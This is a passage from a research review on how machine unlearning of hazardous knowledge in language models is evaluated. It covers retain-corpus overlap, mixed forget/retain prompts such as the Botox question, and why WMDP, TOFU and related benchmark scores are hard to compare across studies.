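| Same field, with some hazardous content | Any | Too high, because the retain loss blocks forgetting |

The usual WMDP evaluation, which uses WikiText as retain data and reports the average MMLU score, belongs in the first row. If a paper reports the virology score separately, the same experiment belongs in the second row. A large drop in that score shows the effect of RMU with WikiText, but a different retain corpus might have protected virology.

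Anyone who uses same-field retain data runs the risk in the third row. If the training text and the test questions come from the same papers, the score can hide damage to the rest of the field, a weakness that TOFU's original design shares. With methods that train the model to predict retain text, the score can also rise because the model is learning. In the experiment with little-known people, several unlearned models scored between 0.76 and 0.80 on the retained knowledge, compared with 0.73 for the original model. The gain surely came from the extra training on neighbours, which more than made up for any damage from unlearning, so the score can't show how large that damage was.

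Researchers can measure this by training a copy of the original model on the retain corpus alone. Suppose the original scores 65% on questions about joint diseases, the copy scores 72%, and the unlearned model scores 66%. The unlearned model seems to have lost nothing compared with the original, but it has lost six points compared with the copy. This control is less necessary for RMU, because its retain loss can't teach the model new facts, though it can still favour the particular texts in the retain set.

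The training and test material should also cover different related topics. If the topic being removed is gout, researchers could train on papers about rheumatoid arthritis and test on kidney stones. If the model also kept its knowledge of kidney stones, the protection would extend beyond the retain corpus, as a hospital would need.

Researchers comparing retain corpora also have to adjust $\alpha$ for each one. A weight of several thousand may be harmless with WikiText, which has little in common with the forget corpus, but may prevent forgetting altogether with text from the same field. If researchers reused the weight they chose for WikiText, same-field text would look worse than it is.

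## Overlap and leakage between what is forgotten and what is kept

A hazardous passage in the retain corpus can block forgetting. The forget and retain sides of an experiment can also overlap in other ways. The table uses gout as the topic to be removed.

| Overlap | Example | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Benign material in the forget corpus | A gout paper explains how the kidneys filter blood | The model loses knowledge it should keep, so gout looks harder to separate from other medicine |
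| Hazardous material in the retain corpus | A kidney paper explains how urate crystals damage joints | The retain loss protects knowledge that should go, so gout looks harder to separate |
| A question that needs both kinds of knowledge | Can someone with a kidney transplant take a gout drug? | Most tests leave such questions out, so gout looks easier to separate |
| Test questions in the training data | The retain corpus contains the retain questions | The score hides damage elsewhere, so gout looks easier to separate |

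WMDP's biology forget corpus consists of research papers, so it is bound to contain a lot of benign material. The amount of hazardous material in a retain corpus is harder to estimate, because researchers try to keep it out and can't easily tell whether they succeeded.

### What keyword exclusion misses

Li and colleagues relied partly on keyword exclusion to build WMDP's biology retain corpus. In this method, researchers list terms for the hazardous topics and drop any candidate document that contains one. A looser version drops only documents that contain several of the terms.

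The rule matches words, so it misses papers that state the same facts in other terms. If the list contains "gout" and "uric acid", the rule misses a paper on podagra, an old name for gout in the big toe. It also misses papers that mention only "monosodium urate", papers in French, and papers that describe needle-shaped crystals in a swollen joint without naming the disease. A longer list catches more of these papers but also discards more benign ones, such as those on a fever disorder that the gout drug colchicine also treats.

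General text can contain hazardous material too. Wikipedia has articles on toxins and dangerous viruses, so a retain corpus drawn from it may include some of them.

An audit could measure the overlap that remains. A program can find passages that appear in both corpora, but it will miss paraphrases. Experts can look for those in a random sample, but it has to be large. If they read 1,000 passages and find nothing hazardous, the hazardous share of the retain corpus could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. With RMU's retain weight of 1,200, even that could matter. In the worst case, where the model represents those passages just like the forget corpus, the activations would move only about a fifth as far as intended.

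### The Botox question

Even if the forget and retain sets were perfectly clean, some questions would need knowledge from both. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that has unlearned how to make and use biological weapons. A user asks it whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is a brand of botulinum toxin, which doctors inject in tiny doses to prevent chronic migraine but which could also be used as a weapon. The question could belong to either set, so it is unclear how a well-unlearned model should answer.

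Hu and colleagues built the BLUR benchmark to test this kind of overlap. But most of its prompts are much simpler than the Botox question, and they extend earlier experiments by several of the same researchers.

### Pairs of questions about invented authors

In the earlier experiments, Thaker and colleagues paired TOFU questions, one about an author the model should forget and one about an author it should remember. In the example they give, the retrained reference model made up an answer about the first author and answered the question about the second correctly.

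The unlearned models tended to treat both questions alike. A model trained to prefer refusals declined to answer either. ECO, which uses a classifier to decide which prompts to corrupt, left this one intact and answered both questions correctly, so it revealed the forgotten author. Over the whole set, both methods more often treated the pair as a forget question, and their scores on the retained half fell sharply. Gradient ascent was much more stable, but it scored lower than the other two methods on retain questions alone.

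### Joined questions on four benchmarks

BLUR repeats this experiment on TOFU and extends it to three more benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Forget questions | Retain questions |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Invented authors in the 10% forget set | The other invented authors |
| Harry Potter | 200 questions written by a language model | 1,000 questions about ten other fiction series |
| WMDP | Biology and chemistry questions without their answer options | 713 questions on seven college subjects |
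| RWKU | 1,702 questions about celebrities | Questions on unrelated subjects such as car brands |

The joined questions are mostly unrelated. For WMDP, a prompt might ask about a virus and then about number theory. BLUR therefore mainly tests whether a model can handle two subjects in one prompt, and is a weaker test of whether it can separate two bodies of knowledge that depend on each other. The WMDP part also includes chemistry questions, although the models unlearned only the biology and cybersecurity corpora and there was no forget corpus for chemistry.

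Hu and colleagues scored each answer by how much of the original model's wording it reproduced in the same order. They tested gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, and also tested the first two with an added term that keeps the model close to its old predictions on retain text. The table averages their published scores over the four benchmarks. Lower scores are better on forget questions, and higher scores are better on retain questions.

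| Method | Forget question alone | Retain question alone | Retain question when joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| NPO | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| NPO with retain term | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| SCRUB | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Joining the questions roughly halved the retain scores, though the effect differed between benchmarks. The score for plain gradient ascent fell only from 0.32 to 0.31 on TOFU, in line with the earlier experiment, but from 0.23 to 0.06 on WMDP.

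Hu and colleagues conclude that simple methods such as gradient ascent often match or beat newer ones. The evidence that they match is convincing. Gradient ascent and NPO produced equal forgetting on average and scored about the same on joined questions, although NPO was designed to be gentler. The evidence that simple methods are better is weaker. With the retain term, gradient ascent scored higher than NPO on joined questions in all four benchmarks, but it also produced less forgetting in all four, so it may just have changed the model less. The same problem affects the results for SCRUB, which had the best joined scores on WMDP and RWKU and the weakest forgetting. The test did not include RMU.

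Some of the models also gave poor answers when the questions were asked separately. After gradient ascent on WMDP, answers to retain questions alone had a perplexity of 108, compared with 1.4 for the original model's answers. Such a high perplexity suggests that many of the answers were close to nonsense.

### How much of the drop comes from unlearning

The paper doesn't report how well the original model's answers to joined questions match its answers to single ones. A model answering two questions together may word each answer differently or run out of space, so some of the drop could occur without any unlearning.

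Ling and colleagues placed a WMDP question before an MMLU question and tested the RMU model, with the original Zephyr-7B as a control. The original lost 2.2 points, compared with 27 for the RMU model. The table shows MMLU accuracy for a second model, Qwen3-8B, averaged over ten runs.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | MMLU alone | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.9% | 73.0% |
| RMU | 57.3% | 44.5% |
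| RA² | 66.6% | 50.6% |

The original models lost almost nothing, so nearly all of the drop comes from unlearning. This is stronger evidence than BLUR's, at least for multiple-choice questions.

Another study found that part of the trouble can come from having two questions at all. Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, tested prompts that paired forget and retain questions in both orders. Their separability score is

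$$\text{SEPS} = \max(\text{RIS} - \text{FIS},\, 0)$$

where RIS is the average score on the retain questions in these mixed prompts and FIS is the average on the forget questions. A model that answers every retain question and no forget question scores 1. One that treats both alike scores 0.

They compared these mixed prompts with prompts that contained two retain questions or two forget questions. Models trained to say "I don't know" often refused the second of two retain questions, although neither concerned a forgotten author. They also answered the first of two forget questions more often than when it appeared alone. These models had learned how to respond to a single question, and adding a second disrupted that behavior whatever its subject. With methods that don't train a fixed refusal, such as gradient ascent, including a forget question in the prompt lowered the score on the retain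 question to about the level of a forget question.

Models that score well on single questions can still fail when a prompt mixes questions to forget with questions to keep. One method that pushes predictions on forget text towards randomness scored 0.72 for utility and 0.97 for forgetting when the model had to forget two authors, but only 0.04 for separability. Jeung and colleagues then trained models on mixed prompts, applying the forget loss only to the forget part. Separability rose to 0.18 with random outputs as the target and to 0.55 with refusals. The models also did fairly well on prompts with up to eight questions, so they had learned more than the two-question format. This shows that a model can learn to separate questions about different invented authors, but not that the same training would help with Botox, where there is only one question.

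### Forget terms among the wrong answers

A single word can also mix forget and retain content in one prompt. Thaker and colleagues found that RMU models failed ordinary MMLU questions when one wrong answer was replaced with the name of a virus. They excluded questions containing "except" or "not", because the virus might have been a correct answer to those. RMU-LAT, the variant with adversarial training, did even worse, scoring below chance in every subject group they reported.

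For BLUR, Hu and colleagues replaced the single virus name with lists of terms. For WMDP, they used technical phrases that a program extracted from every article in the forget corpora, and for RWKU, they used the names of the 200 celebrities. They then replaced one wrong answer in each MMLU question with a random term. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, a smaller drop than the 28 points in the earlier experiment. A random technical phrase is probably a weaker trigger than a virus name that appears throughout the corpus. Accuracy changed by less than one point for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB.

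This conflicts with experiments by Dang and colleagues, in which methods related to NPO lost more accuracy on altered questions than RMU and related methods did. The two groups may have trained their NPO models to different strengths.

BLUR's version of the test may also be too lenient. Inserting the names of TOFU's invented authors as wrong answers raised MMLU accuracy by about four to five points for all five methods, presumably because an unknown novelist is easy to rule out as the answer to a mathematics question. An unchanged score could therefore hide a small loss. Hu and colleagues suggest that scores also stayed stable because gradient ascent and NPO make the forget terms less likely, which steers the model away from wrong answers that contain them. Putting the terms in the question instead would remove both advantages.

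### Questions that nobody can split

A developer could split joined questions and send each part to the model separately. That wouldn't work for the Botox question or for the 50 crossover questions in BLUR's appendix. The crossover questions require models that have unlearned Harry Potter to compare its characters and objects with those in *The Lord of the Rings*. One is about how the One Ring and the Elder Wand reflect the corrupting influence of power.

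A language model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for forgetting (how little it revealed about Harry Potter) and for retention (how much correct information it gave about *The Lord of the Rings*). Most answers scored 5 for forgetting, but more than 80% scored below 3 for retention. One model's answer just repeated the question, and it scored 5 for forgetting and 1 for retention.

These questions are closer to the real difficulty than the joined ones, but the original model, Llama 2 7B, wasn't very good at them either. In its printed answer, the One Ring isn't a physical object. Without its scores on all 50 questions, it is hard to say how much knowledge the unlearning destroyed. A comparison between two novels also differs from the Botox question, because explaining how Botox works requires some knowledge of the toxin, whereas a reader can understand *The Lord of the Rings* without Harry Potter.

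### Facts that appear on both sides

A data set can include controlled overlap by stating the same facts in the forget corpus and the retain corpus. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) starts with the example of a newspaper that wants its report on an earthquake removed from a model. Wikipedia describes the same earthquake, so the model should forget the newspaper's wording but still know about the event.

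One experiment uses 120 invented professors with 20 facts each, described in five documents that each have a different style, such as an interview or a career timeline. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document also has 12 professors of its own. The model learns all five documents and then has to forget one. If $K_f$ is the knowledge in that document and $K_r$ the knowledge in the other four, the model should lose $K_f \setminus K_r$, the facts found only in the forgotten document, and keep $K_f \cap K_r$, the shared facts. It should therefore still know 60 of the 72 professors in the forgotten document.

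The table shows scores out of 100 for how closely the answers match the correct ones.

| Model | Only in the forgotten document | Shared by all five | Only in the kept documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Retrained reference | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
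| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |

The retrained reference model shows that a model can lose one set of facts and keep the other almost perfectly. None of the nine methods in the study came close to that result. They lowered scores on shared knowledge to between 33.5 and 74.0, while scores on the facts meant to be forgotten were still at least 24.3.

The size of the damage partly reflects when the researchers stopped training. They stopped each method after the first pass that took the score on facts from the kept documents below 70, so every model had lost at least 15 points there by design. The difference between shared facts and facts found only in the kept documents is more informative. Relative to the reference, eight of the nine methods removed a larger share of the shared facts, and RMU removed about the same share of both. This happened even though the model had been trained on the shared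 facts five times and originally scored highest on them. Even with training on a retain corpus that restated every shared fact in four other styles, gradient ascent left the model about 35 points below the reference on those facts.

DUSK is a good model of benign material in a forget corpus, such as a paragraph on kidneys in a gout paper. Its rule that a fact should survive if any kept document supports it suits copyright but not hazards. A hazardous fact is still hazardous when a kept document also states it, and under this rule the model would be expected to retain the fact if a keyword filter missed a single passage containing it. A version for hazardous knowledge would need experts to label each fact separately, regardless of which documents it came from.

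Some methods try to leave shared knowledge alone. In their survey, Lizzo and Heck describe UNLEARN, a method of their own that looks for the directions in a model's parameters that a task depends on. It then subtracts the part that the forget task has in common with the tasks to be kept. For one forget direction $f$ and retain directions $r_j$ at right angles to each other, the calculation is

$$f' = f - \sum_j \frac{f\cdot r_j}{r_j\cdot r_j}\, r_j$$

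and the method removes only $f'$. If $f$ is $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the only retain direction is $(1, 0)$, then $f'$ is $(0, 0.6)$, and everything along the shared axis survives. This would protect general biology when the target is virology. But if a dangerous ability consists mostly of skills that benign work also requires, little of it lies outside the shared directions, and the method would leave most of it in place.

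### Test questions in the training data

The effect of a leaked test question depends on which corpus contains it. If the forget corpus contains a question from the forget test, removal looks more complete than it is, because the method can suppress that question without affecting related ones. If the retain corpus contains a question from the retain test, the damage to retained knowledge looks smaller than it is. If the retain corpus contains the answer to a forget question, it counteracts removal and makes the method look worse than it is.

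Leakage is sometimes part of the design, as in TOFU, but in other cases it is avoidable. PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of harmful requests and responses, has a separate test set, yet Thaker and colleagues cite two papers that claim success on the same questions they used for training. Searching the forget and retain sets for copies of the test questions would catch the simplest cases. Paraphrases are harder to find, for the same reasons that keyword exclusion misses hazardous papers.

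Problems can also arise after unlearning, because later training on benign text, especially text related to the forgotten topic, can bring answers back.

### Whether disjoint sets are a flaw

Thaker and colleagues object that separate forget and retain questions reward methods that only classify prompts. When every question clearly belongs to one set, which isn't true of real requests, a method can score well by recognising the subject and answering badly whenever it is the forbidden one.

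There are reasonable arguments for separate sets. They make results easy to interpret, since everyone agrees on what the model should do with each question, and some tests depend on them. For example, Deeb and Roger needed facts that didn't imply one another to find out whether unlearning had removed information or hidden it. If a method fails on clearly separate questions, researchers can also reject it without running a harder test.

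No passage should appear in both the forget and retain corpora, because the two losses would then push the model in opposite directions on the same text. Using separate test questions for each set is a fair simplification for a first test, but it is not evidence that the knowledge itself is separate. Benchmark designers choose which questions to leave out, and if they leave out every question that needs both kinds of knowledge, good results on both sets are only weak evidence that a model can lose one kind and keep the other.

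Most of the mixed questions in BLUR and SEPS are artificial, and failure on a question about viruses followed by one about number theory may matter little to real users. A smaller set of natural questions from doctors, pharmacists and security staff would probably be more useful than thousands of random pairs.

### What the right answer would be

Ideally, a model given a joined prompt would answer the retain question and not the forget question, but it is unclear how it should handle the forget part. The retrained reference model in TOFU made up an answer. Matching it would fit the definition of unlearning, but a made-up answer about a drug could hurt someone. Saying "I don't know" is safer for the user, though Hu and colleagues point out that it doesn't match a retrained model and may reveal that the model has unlearned something.

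When the aim is safety rather than privacy, it matters less whether anyone can tell that a model has unlearned a subject. It is then better for the model to plainly refuse the hazardous part of a question and fully answer the rest than to imitate the reference model.

When a question needs both kinds of knowledge, Ling and colleagues define an answer as benign if it neither conveys the knowledge chosen for removal nor helps someone infer or retrieve it. Under this definition, a model may say that doctors use Botox to prevent chronic migraine, but it is less clear whether it may explain that the toxin blocks signals from nerves. That fact is in any pharmacology textbook, and patients may want to know it, but it also helps explain why the toxin is dangerous. Applied strictly, the rule against helping with inference would exclude a lot of ordinary biology.

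A retrained reference model could replace some of this judgement with measurement. Ling and colleagues gave two *Deep Ignorance* models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, 3,000 MMLU questions that each followed a WMDP question. The two models should answer these harmless questions similarly, so an unlearned model that departs from both has probably been damaged. RA² came closest to them. The comparison works because the text removed by the filter has little to do with the MMLU questions. The two models might disagree on the Botox question, since a filter that looks for toxins could also have removed papers on migraine treatment. An unlearned model that matched the filtered one would then fail to provide a fact that patients need.

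## Why results from different studies cannot be compared

Researchers can compare unlearning methods without first settling cases like the Botox question, but they have to run the same test and score it the same way, and often they do neither.

Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 papers from a public GitHub list, which may not represent the whole field. Of these papers, 82% score forget and retain questions, but they use many different benchmarks. Only 31% of the surveyed papers use TOFU or WMDP. Almost half use at least one of the five most common benchmarks, and those papers receive over 80% of the citations. Someone who reads only well-cited work would therefore think the field is much more uniform than it is.

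### One benchmark, several tests

Two studies that use WMDP may have tested models on different sets of questions, because the benchmark exists with 4,157 questions and with 3,668. A paper's date doesn't show which set its researchers used. For example, one version of the paper by Li and colleagues gives the larger number and also cites American policy documents from July 2025, more than a year after the benchmark came out.

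Before any unlearning, Zephyr-7B scores 65.5% on biology and 42.9% on cybersecurity with the larger set, and 63.7% and 44.0% with the smaller one. The choice of questions may not explain all of the difference, because the model's published MMLU scores also differ between the two editions, although MMLU itself didn't change. On college biology, for example, the model scored 65.3% in one and 68.1% in the other, a difference of four questions out of 144. The testing software or the prompts probably differed too. Pal and colleagues started from a third biology score for the same model, 64.7%. Scores in two papers may therefore differ by one or two points before either team has unlearned anything.

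Retain sets vary more than forget sets. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), WMDP's "retain set" is WikiText, which the model trains on. Thaker and colleagues use the term for questions from four MMLU subjects: college biology, virology, college computer science and computer security. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures retention on all of MMLU. BLUR uses questions on seven college subjects, and the study of textbook-style forget corpora averages scores from three general tests.

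Sometimes a reader can't tell which MMLU subjects a paper used. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* describes its retention score as average accuracy on MMLU with a focus on topics similar to biosecurity and cybersecurity. That could mean all 57 subjects or only the related ones. Its method, UUE, scores slightly higher than RMU on this measure for both models tested. If the measure covers all 57 subjects, the result gives almost no evidence about whether UUE preserves knowledge of virology.

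### One unlearned model, many scores

This table shows how much the published results for CUT on Zephyr-7B depend on the choice of score. Every row describes the same unlearned model.

| Score | Result for CUT |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the biology questions | 29.3% |
| 100% minus that accuracy | 70.7% |
| Change in biology accuracy, relative to the starting score | −55.3% |
| Average accuracy on biology and cybersecurity | 27.1% |
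| Harmonic mean of the two accuracies | 26.9% |
| Loss on all of MMLU | 1.5 points |
| Loss on the average of the four related MMLU subjects | 11.6 points |

Pal and colleagues subtract accuracy from 100%, so a higher number means more forgetting, whereas in most other papers a lower number does. Readers can convert the first three scores into one another if they know the model's score before unlearning. They can't recover the separate scores for the two fields from an average.

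The two retention scores differ by a factor of almost eight. The losses for the four methods that Li and colleagues tested show that the scores also rank methods differently.

| Method | Loss on all of MMLU | Loss on the four related subjects |
|---|---|---|
| CUT | 1.5 points | 11.6 points |
| SCRUB | 6.6 points | 6.3 points |
| LLMU | 13.3 points | 10.3 points |
| SSD | 17.0 points | 12.2 points |

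CUT ranks first on MMLU as a whole but third on the related subjects, though it also removed far more hazardous knowledge than the other methods. If a paper reported only one of these scores, readers would have no reason to suspect that CUT ranks differently on the other.

For CUT, the type of average hardly matters, because both forget scores are close to chance. It matters a lot when a method works on only one field. Yang and colleagues combine biology accuracy $b$ and cybersecurity accuracy $c$ with the harmonic mean,

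$$H = \frac{2bc}{b+c}$$

If a method lowers Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 25% and leaves its biology score at 65.5%, the ordinary average of the two scores falls from 54.2% to 45.3%, which is 31% of the way to chance (25%). The harmonic mean falls from 51.8% to 36.2%, or 58% of the way, so the method looks nearly twice as effective.

A single low score pulls the harmonic mean down. This makes it strict when high scores are good but lenient on the forget questions, where low scores are good, so it partly hides the method's failure in one field. The root mean square, which Yang and colleagues use to combine two forget scores on MUSE, has the opposite bias. In the same example, it would fall only 19% of the way to chance.

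### Tuning and stopping points

Even when studies use the same score, a method's result depends on how its settings were chosen. Li and colleagues report two different results for SCRUB on Zephyr-7B in one paper. In the first, the model scores 45.2% on biology, 53.7% on MMLU and 7.09 on MT-Bench, a conversation test on which the original model scored 7.33. In the second, it scores 43.4%, 51.9% and 1.43. The forget scores are close, but the second model can hardly hold a conversation. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though different settings could produce it. A later study could cite either result as SCRUB's performance.

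The rival methods also needed adapting. SCRUB and SSD came from work on image classifiers. For LLMU, Li and colleagues cut each text to 200 characters and replaced the usual stopping rule, a maximum forget loss, with a fixed number of steps. They tried 36 combinations of settings each for LLMU and SSD and at least 18 for SCRUB, but LLMU still ended with an MT-Bench score of 1.00, the lowest possible. Some adaptation is unavoidable when a method moves to a new task, but CUT's lead may partly reflect how well its creators adapted its rivals.

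The stopping point is especially hard to standardise. Yang and colleagues followed unlearning runs on TOFU and found that the training loss moved steadily in one direction while the balance between forgetting and retention first improved and then got worse. The loss is therefore little help in deciding when to stop, and studies have used different rules. Wybitul and colleagues used a retrained reference to choose the stopping point, while the DUSK experiments stopped once retained knowledge had fallen below a fixed score.

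Yang and colleagues also show how much a better search can improve results. They mix the parameters of the original model with those of two unlearned versions, try different proportions, and keep the mixture with the best scores. The table shows the results on WMDP for two variants of gradient ascent, WGA and BS-T.

| Version | Forget accuracy (harmonic mean) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| WGA, ordinary tuning | 27.7% | 51.0% |
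| WGA, mixed | 26.4% | 53.7% |
| BS-T, ordinary tuning | 26.6% | 52.6% |
| BS-T, mixed | 25.9% | 54.1% |

BS-T outperforms WGA when both methods get the same treatment. But mixed WGA outperforms ordinary BS-T on both measures, so a team that searched harder for a good mixture for its own method than for its rival's could wrongly conclude that its own method is better. Some of the gain from mixing may also come from fitting the benchmark, since the procedure chooses mixtures by their benchmark scores.

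### A shared library

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tried most directly to make results comparable. They built a software library that runs nine unlearning methods on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, with 16 measures of success, and published more than 450 models. Before this, RMU's creators had implemented it only for WMDP, and NPO had different formulas for TOFU and MUSE. The official code pages of TOFU and MUSE now direct users to the library.

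Their comparison of eight methods uses the version of TOFU in which Llama 3.2 1B must forget 20 authors. They allowed each method 27 tuning trials, although the settings they list for gradient difference come to only 20. They combined three scores with the harmonic mean. The forgetting score is high when little of the targeted knowledge is left. The privacy score is high when the model resembles a retrained reference on tests that try to detect whether a text was in the training data. The utility score measures the model's other knowledge and how fluently it writes. The table shows four of the methods. SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO.

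| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three combined | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

Gradient difference ranks last of the eight methods when the privacy score is included and first when it is left out. The paper lists the reference, a model that was never trained on the authors, at 0.58 in both rankings, but the paper's formula gives about 0.47 without privacy. In the ranking without privacy, six of the eight methods score higher than the reference. That ranking can't be a correct measure of unlearning, because the reference is the ideal result.

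In this scheme, only the privacy score penalises a model for forgetting more than the reference would. A standard for hazardous knowledge could drop that score, since nobody needs to hide that a model once knew some virology, but it would then need another penalty for excessive forgetting, such as a score on nearby knowledge.

The tuning may also have put gradient difference at an unfair disadvantage. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone, because a real developer wouldn't have the retrained reference model that the privacy score needs. That choice favours versions that forget too much, which then place lower in the final ranking. A milder version of gradient difference, discarded during tuning, might have ranked higher. The researchers warn that how settings are chosen can change the rankings a lot.

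Tuning on the forget questions has been considered acceptable for TOFU because those questions are exactly what the model should forget. This reasoning doesn't apply to WMDP, whose questions are only a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

Improving a benchmark can also create another incompatible version. The library's comparison replaces TOFU's original test questions with paraphrases, and the library offers new starting models and redefines the truth ratio. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and the wrong answers an average of 0.1. The formula by Maini and colleagues gives a ratio of 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, while the library's gives 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8. A model that knows the fact therefore gets a low value under the original formula and a high value under the library's.

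The combined score is just as easy to misread, because studies calculate it differently. The library uses a harmonic mean, which gives a score of zero to a Llama model that has forgotten nothing. Yang and colleagues run their methods on the same library but combine forgetting and retention on TOFU with a root mean square. Their Llama 3.2 1B scores 5.2 before unlearning, and the best unlearned version scores 8.1.

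Studies can rule out differences in training by testing the same models. RippleBench, for example, tested snapshots that another group had published. When two teams get different results from the same snapshot, the difference must come from their tests. Shared snapshots are therefore very useful for studying evaluations. They are less useful for ranking methods, because they preserve one group's tuning choices and anyone with a new method has to train their own model.

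### Checking the measures themselves

A common library is of limited use if its measures are poor, so Dorna and colleagues tested 12 measures of remaining knowledge on TOFU models. They trained thirty models on facts about the 20 authors, written as question-answer pairs, paraphrases or biographies, and another thirty on similar material without those facts. A measure's faithfulness is the probability that a randomly chosen model from the first group scores higher than one from the second, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

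They also checked whether a measure could be fooled by hidden knowledge. They trained unlearned models and retrained references briefly on the forgotten facts. If $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{unl}}$ are the resulting rises in the measure, its robustness is

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{ref}}}{\Delta_{\text{unl}}},\,1\right)$$

If the score rises by 0.2 in the reference model and 0.4 in the unlearned model, $R$ is 0.5. The unlearned model recovers faster than a model learning the facts for the first time, so it probably still had some knowledge that the measure did not detect.

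The truth ratio was the most faithful measure, at 0.95, but its robustness to this retraining was only 0.43. ROUGE, the overlap in wording that many studies report, scored 0.79 for faithfulness and 0.48 for robustness. Extraction strength was the best overall, with 0.92 and 0.68. Researchers compute it by giving the model more and more of the correct answer until it can finish the rest. If the model needs three words of a ten-word answer, the score is 0.7.

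These results come from one small model and data about invented authors. None of the 12 measures is multiple-choice accuracy, which most studies use to score WMDP. A similar check for WMDP would need groups of models that differ only in whether they have learned hazardous biology. The filtered and unfiltered models in *Deep Ignorance* would be a start, but there are far fewer than sixty.

### What a standard would have to settle

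A standard for removing hazardous knowledge would first have to define the aim of removal. Thaker and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of particular training data, and to call the removal of a general topic "censorship" or "alignment". Most WMDP experiments aren't unlearning by that definition. The aim affects what counts as success. If it is to undo the effect of certain papers, the model should match one retrained without them. A model meant to be of no help to an attacker should fail even on questions the retrained model could answer from general biology.

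They also recommend experiments on facts added by fine-tuning. Such experiments are sensible for checking measures, but a standard based only on them would leave out the hard case of knowledge from pretraining.

The scope also includes the attacker. Thaker and colleagues suggest that papers state what questions an attacker may ask, whether they can download or fine-tune the model, and how much of its output they can see. Without these details, a prompt classifier such as ECO can appear in the same table as a method that changes the model's parameters, as if both offered the same protection.

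Next, a standard would have to specify the neighbouring subjects that every paper must report. The four MMLU subjects are the obvious minimum, because Li and colleagues already reported them and they are very easy to run. But they aren't a good permanent choice, because GPT-4 scored only 58.2% on the virology questions, six points above Zephyr-7B, while it scored 93.9% on college biology. Either the virology questions are unusually hard or many have faulty answers. The standard would soon need better questions, written by people who know which virology doctors and vaccine laboratories use. Those writers would also have to decide whether a model should keep that knowledge, since published experiments differ on this.

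Rules for reporting are easier to agree on. A paper could state the number of WMDP questions, the testing software and the exact retain corpus. It could give accuracy for each field and each neighbouring subject, before and after unlearning, so that readers can compute whichever average they prefer. It could also list every setting tried and the rule for choosing among them. Li and colleagues did part of this by plotting WMDP and MMLU scores for the settings they searched for each of the four methods. Such a plot lets readers compare methods at the same level of forgetting, which a table with one row per method usually doesn't allow.

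### Who could set one

The maintainers of shared software have the most immediate influence, because many researchers will report whatever the program prints by default. Competitions can also spread a scoring rule. Dorna and colleagues took their ranking procedure from an unlearning contest at SemEval-2025, part of a series of language technology competitions. Neither software maintainers nor competition organizers are well placed to decide which biology is too dangerous for a public model.

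AI companies have private tests that are closer to real hazards, but they also have an interest in rules that their own models pass. Government institutes could bring in biosecurity experts and keep the most sensitive questions secret. Li and colleagues hoped that WMDP would inform the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework. They also suggested that experts could test a model more closely if it scored above some threshold.

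Small differences in procedure would matter if a threshold were used to decide which models need closer testing. With a threshold of 65% on biology, the unmodified Zephyr-7B would need closer testing based on its score on the larger set of questions, but not based on its score on the smaller one.

### Whether to wait

There are serious reasons not to fix a standard now. If the field had settled on a combined score for forgetting and utility, gradient difference would have looked like the best method in the library's comparison, and an ideal model would have looked mediocre. BLUR's joined questions have already changed how some methods rank. Thaker and colleagues argue that researchers haven't yet agreed on what unlearning means for language models, and that existing benchmarks encourage them to fit methods to known questions. An official test would strengthen that incentive. Hazards also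 change, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that WMDP is a static benchmark that can't anticipate new threats.

These objections apply mainly to a fixed set of questions or a single ranking score. They hardly apply to reporting rules, since a paper's raw scores and settings remain useful when a better measure arrives. Papers should probably be required to report those now, and the choice of a ranking score should wait until someone has tested the candidates on hazardous knowledge. When the questions change, the new set should have its own version number, and researchers should run a few of the same models on both sets to show how much of a difference in results comes from the questions.
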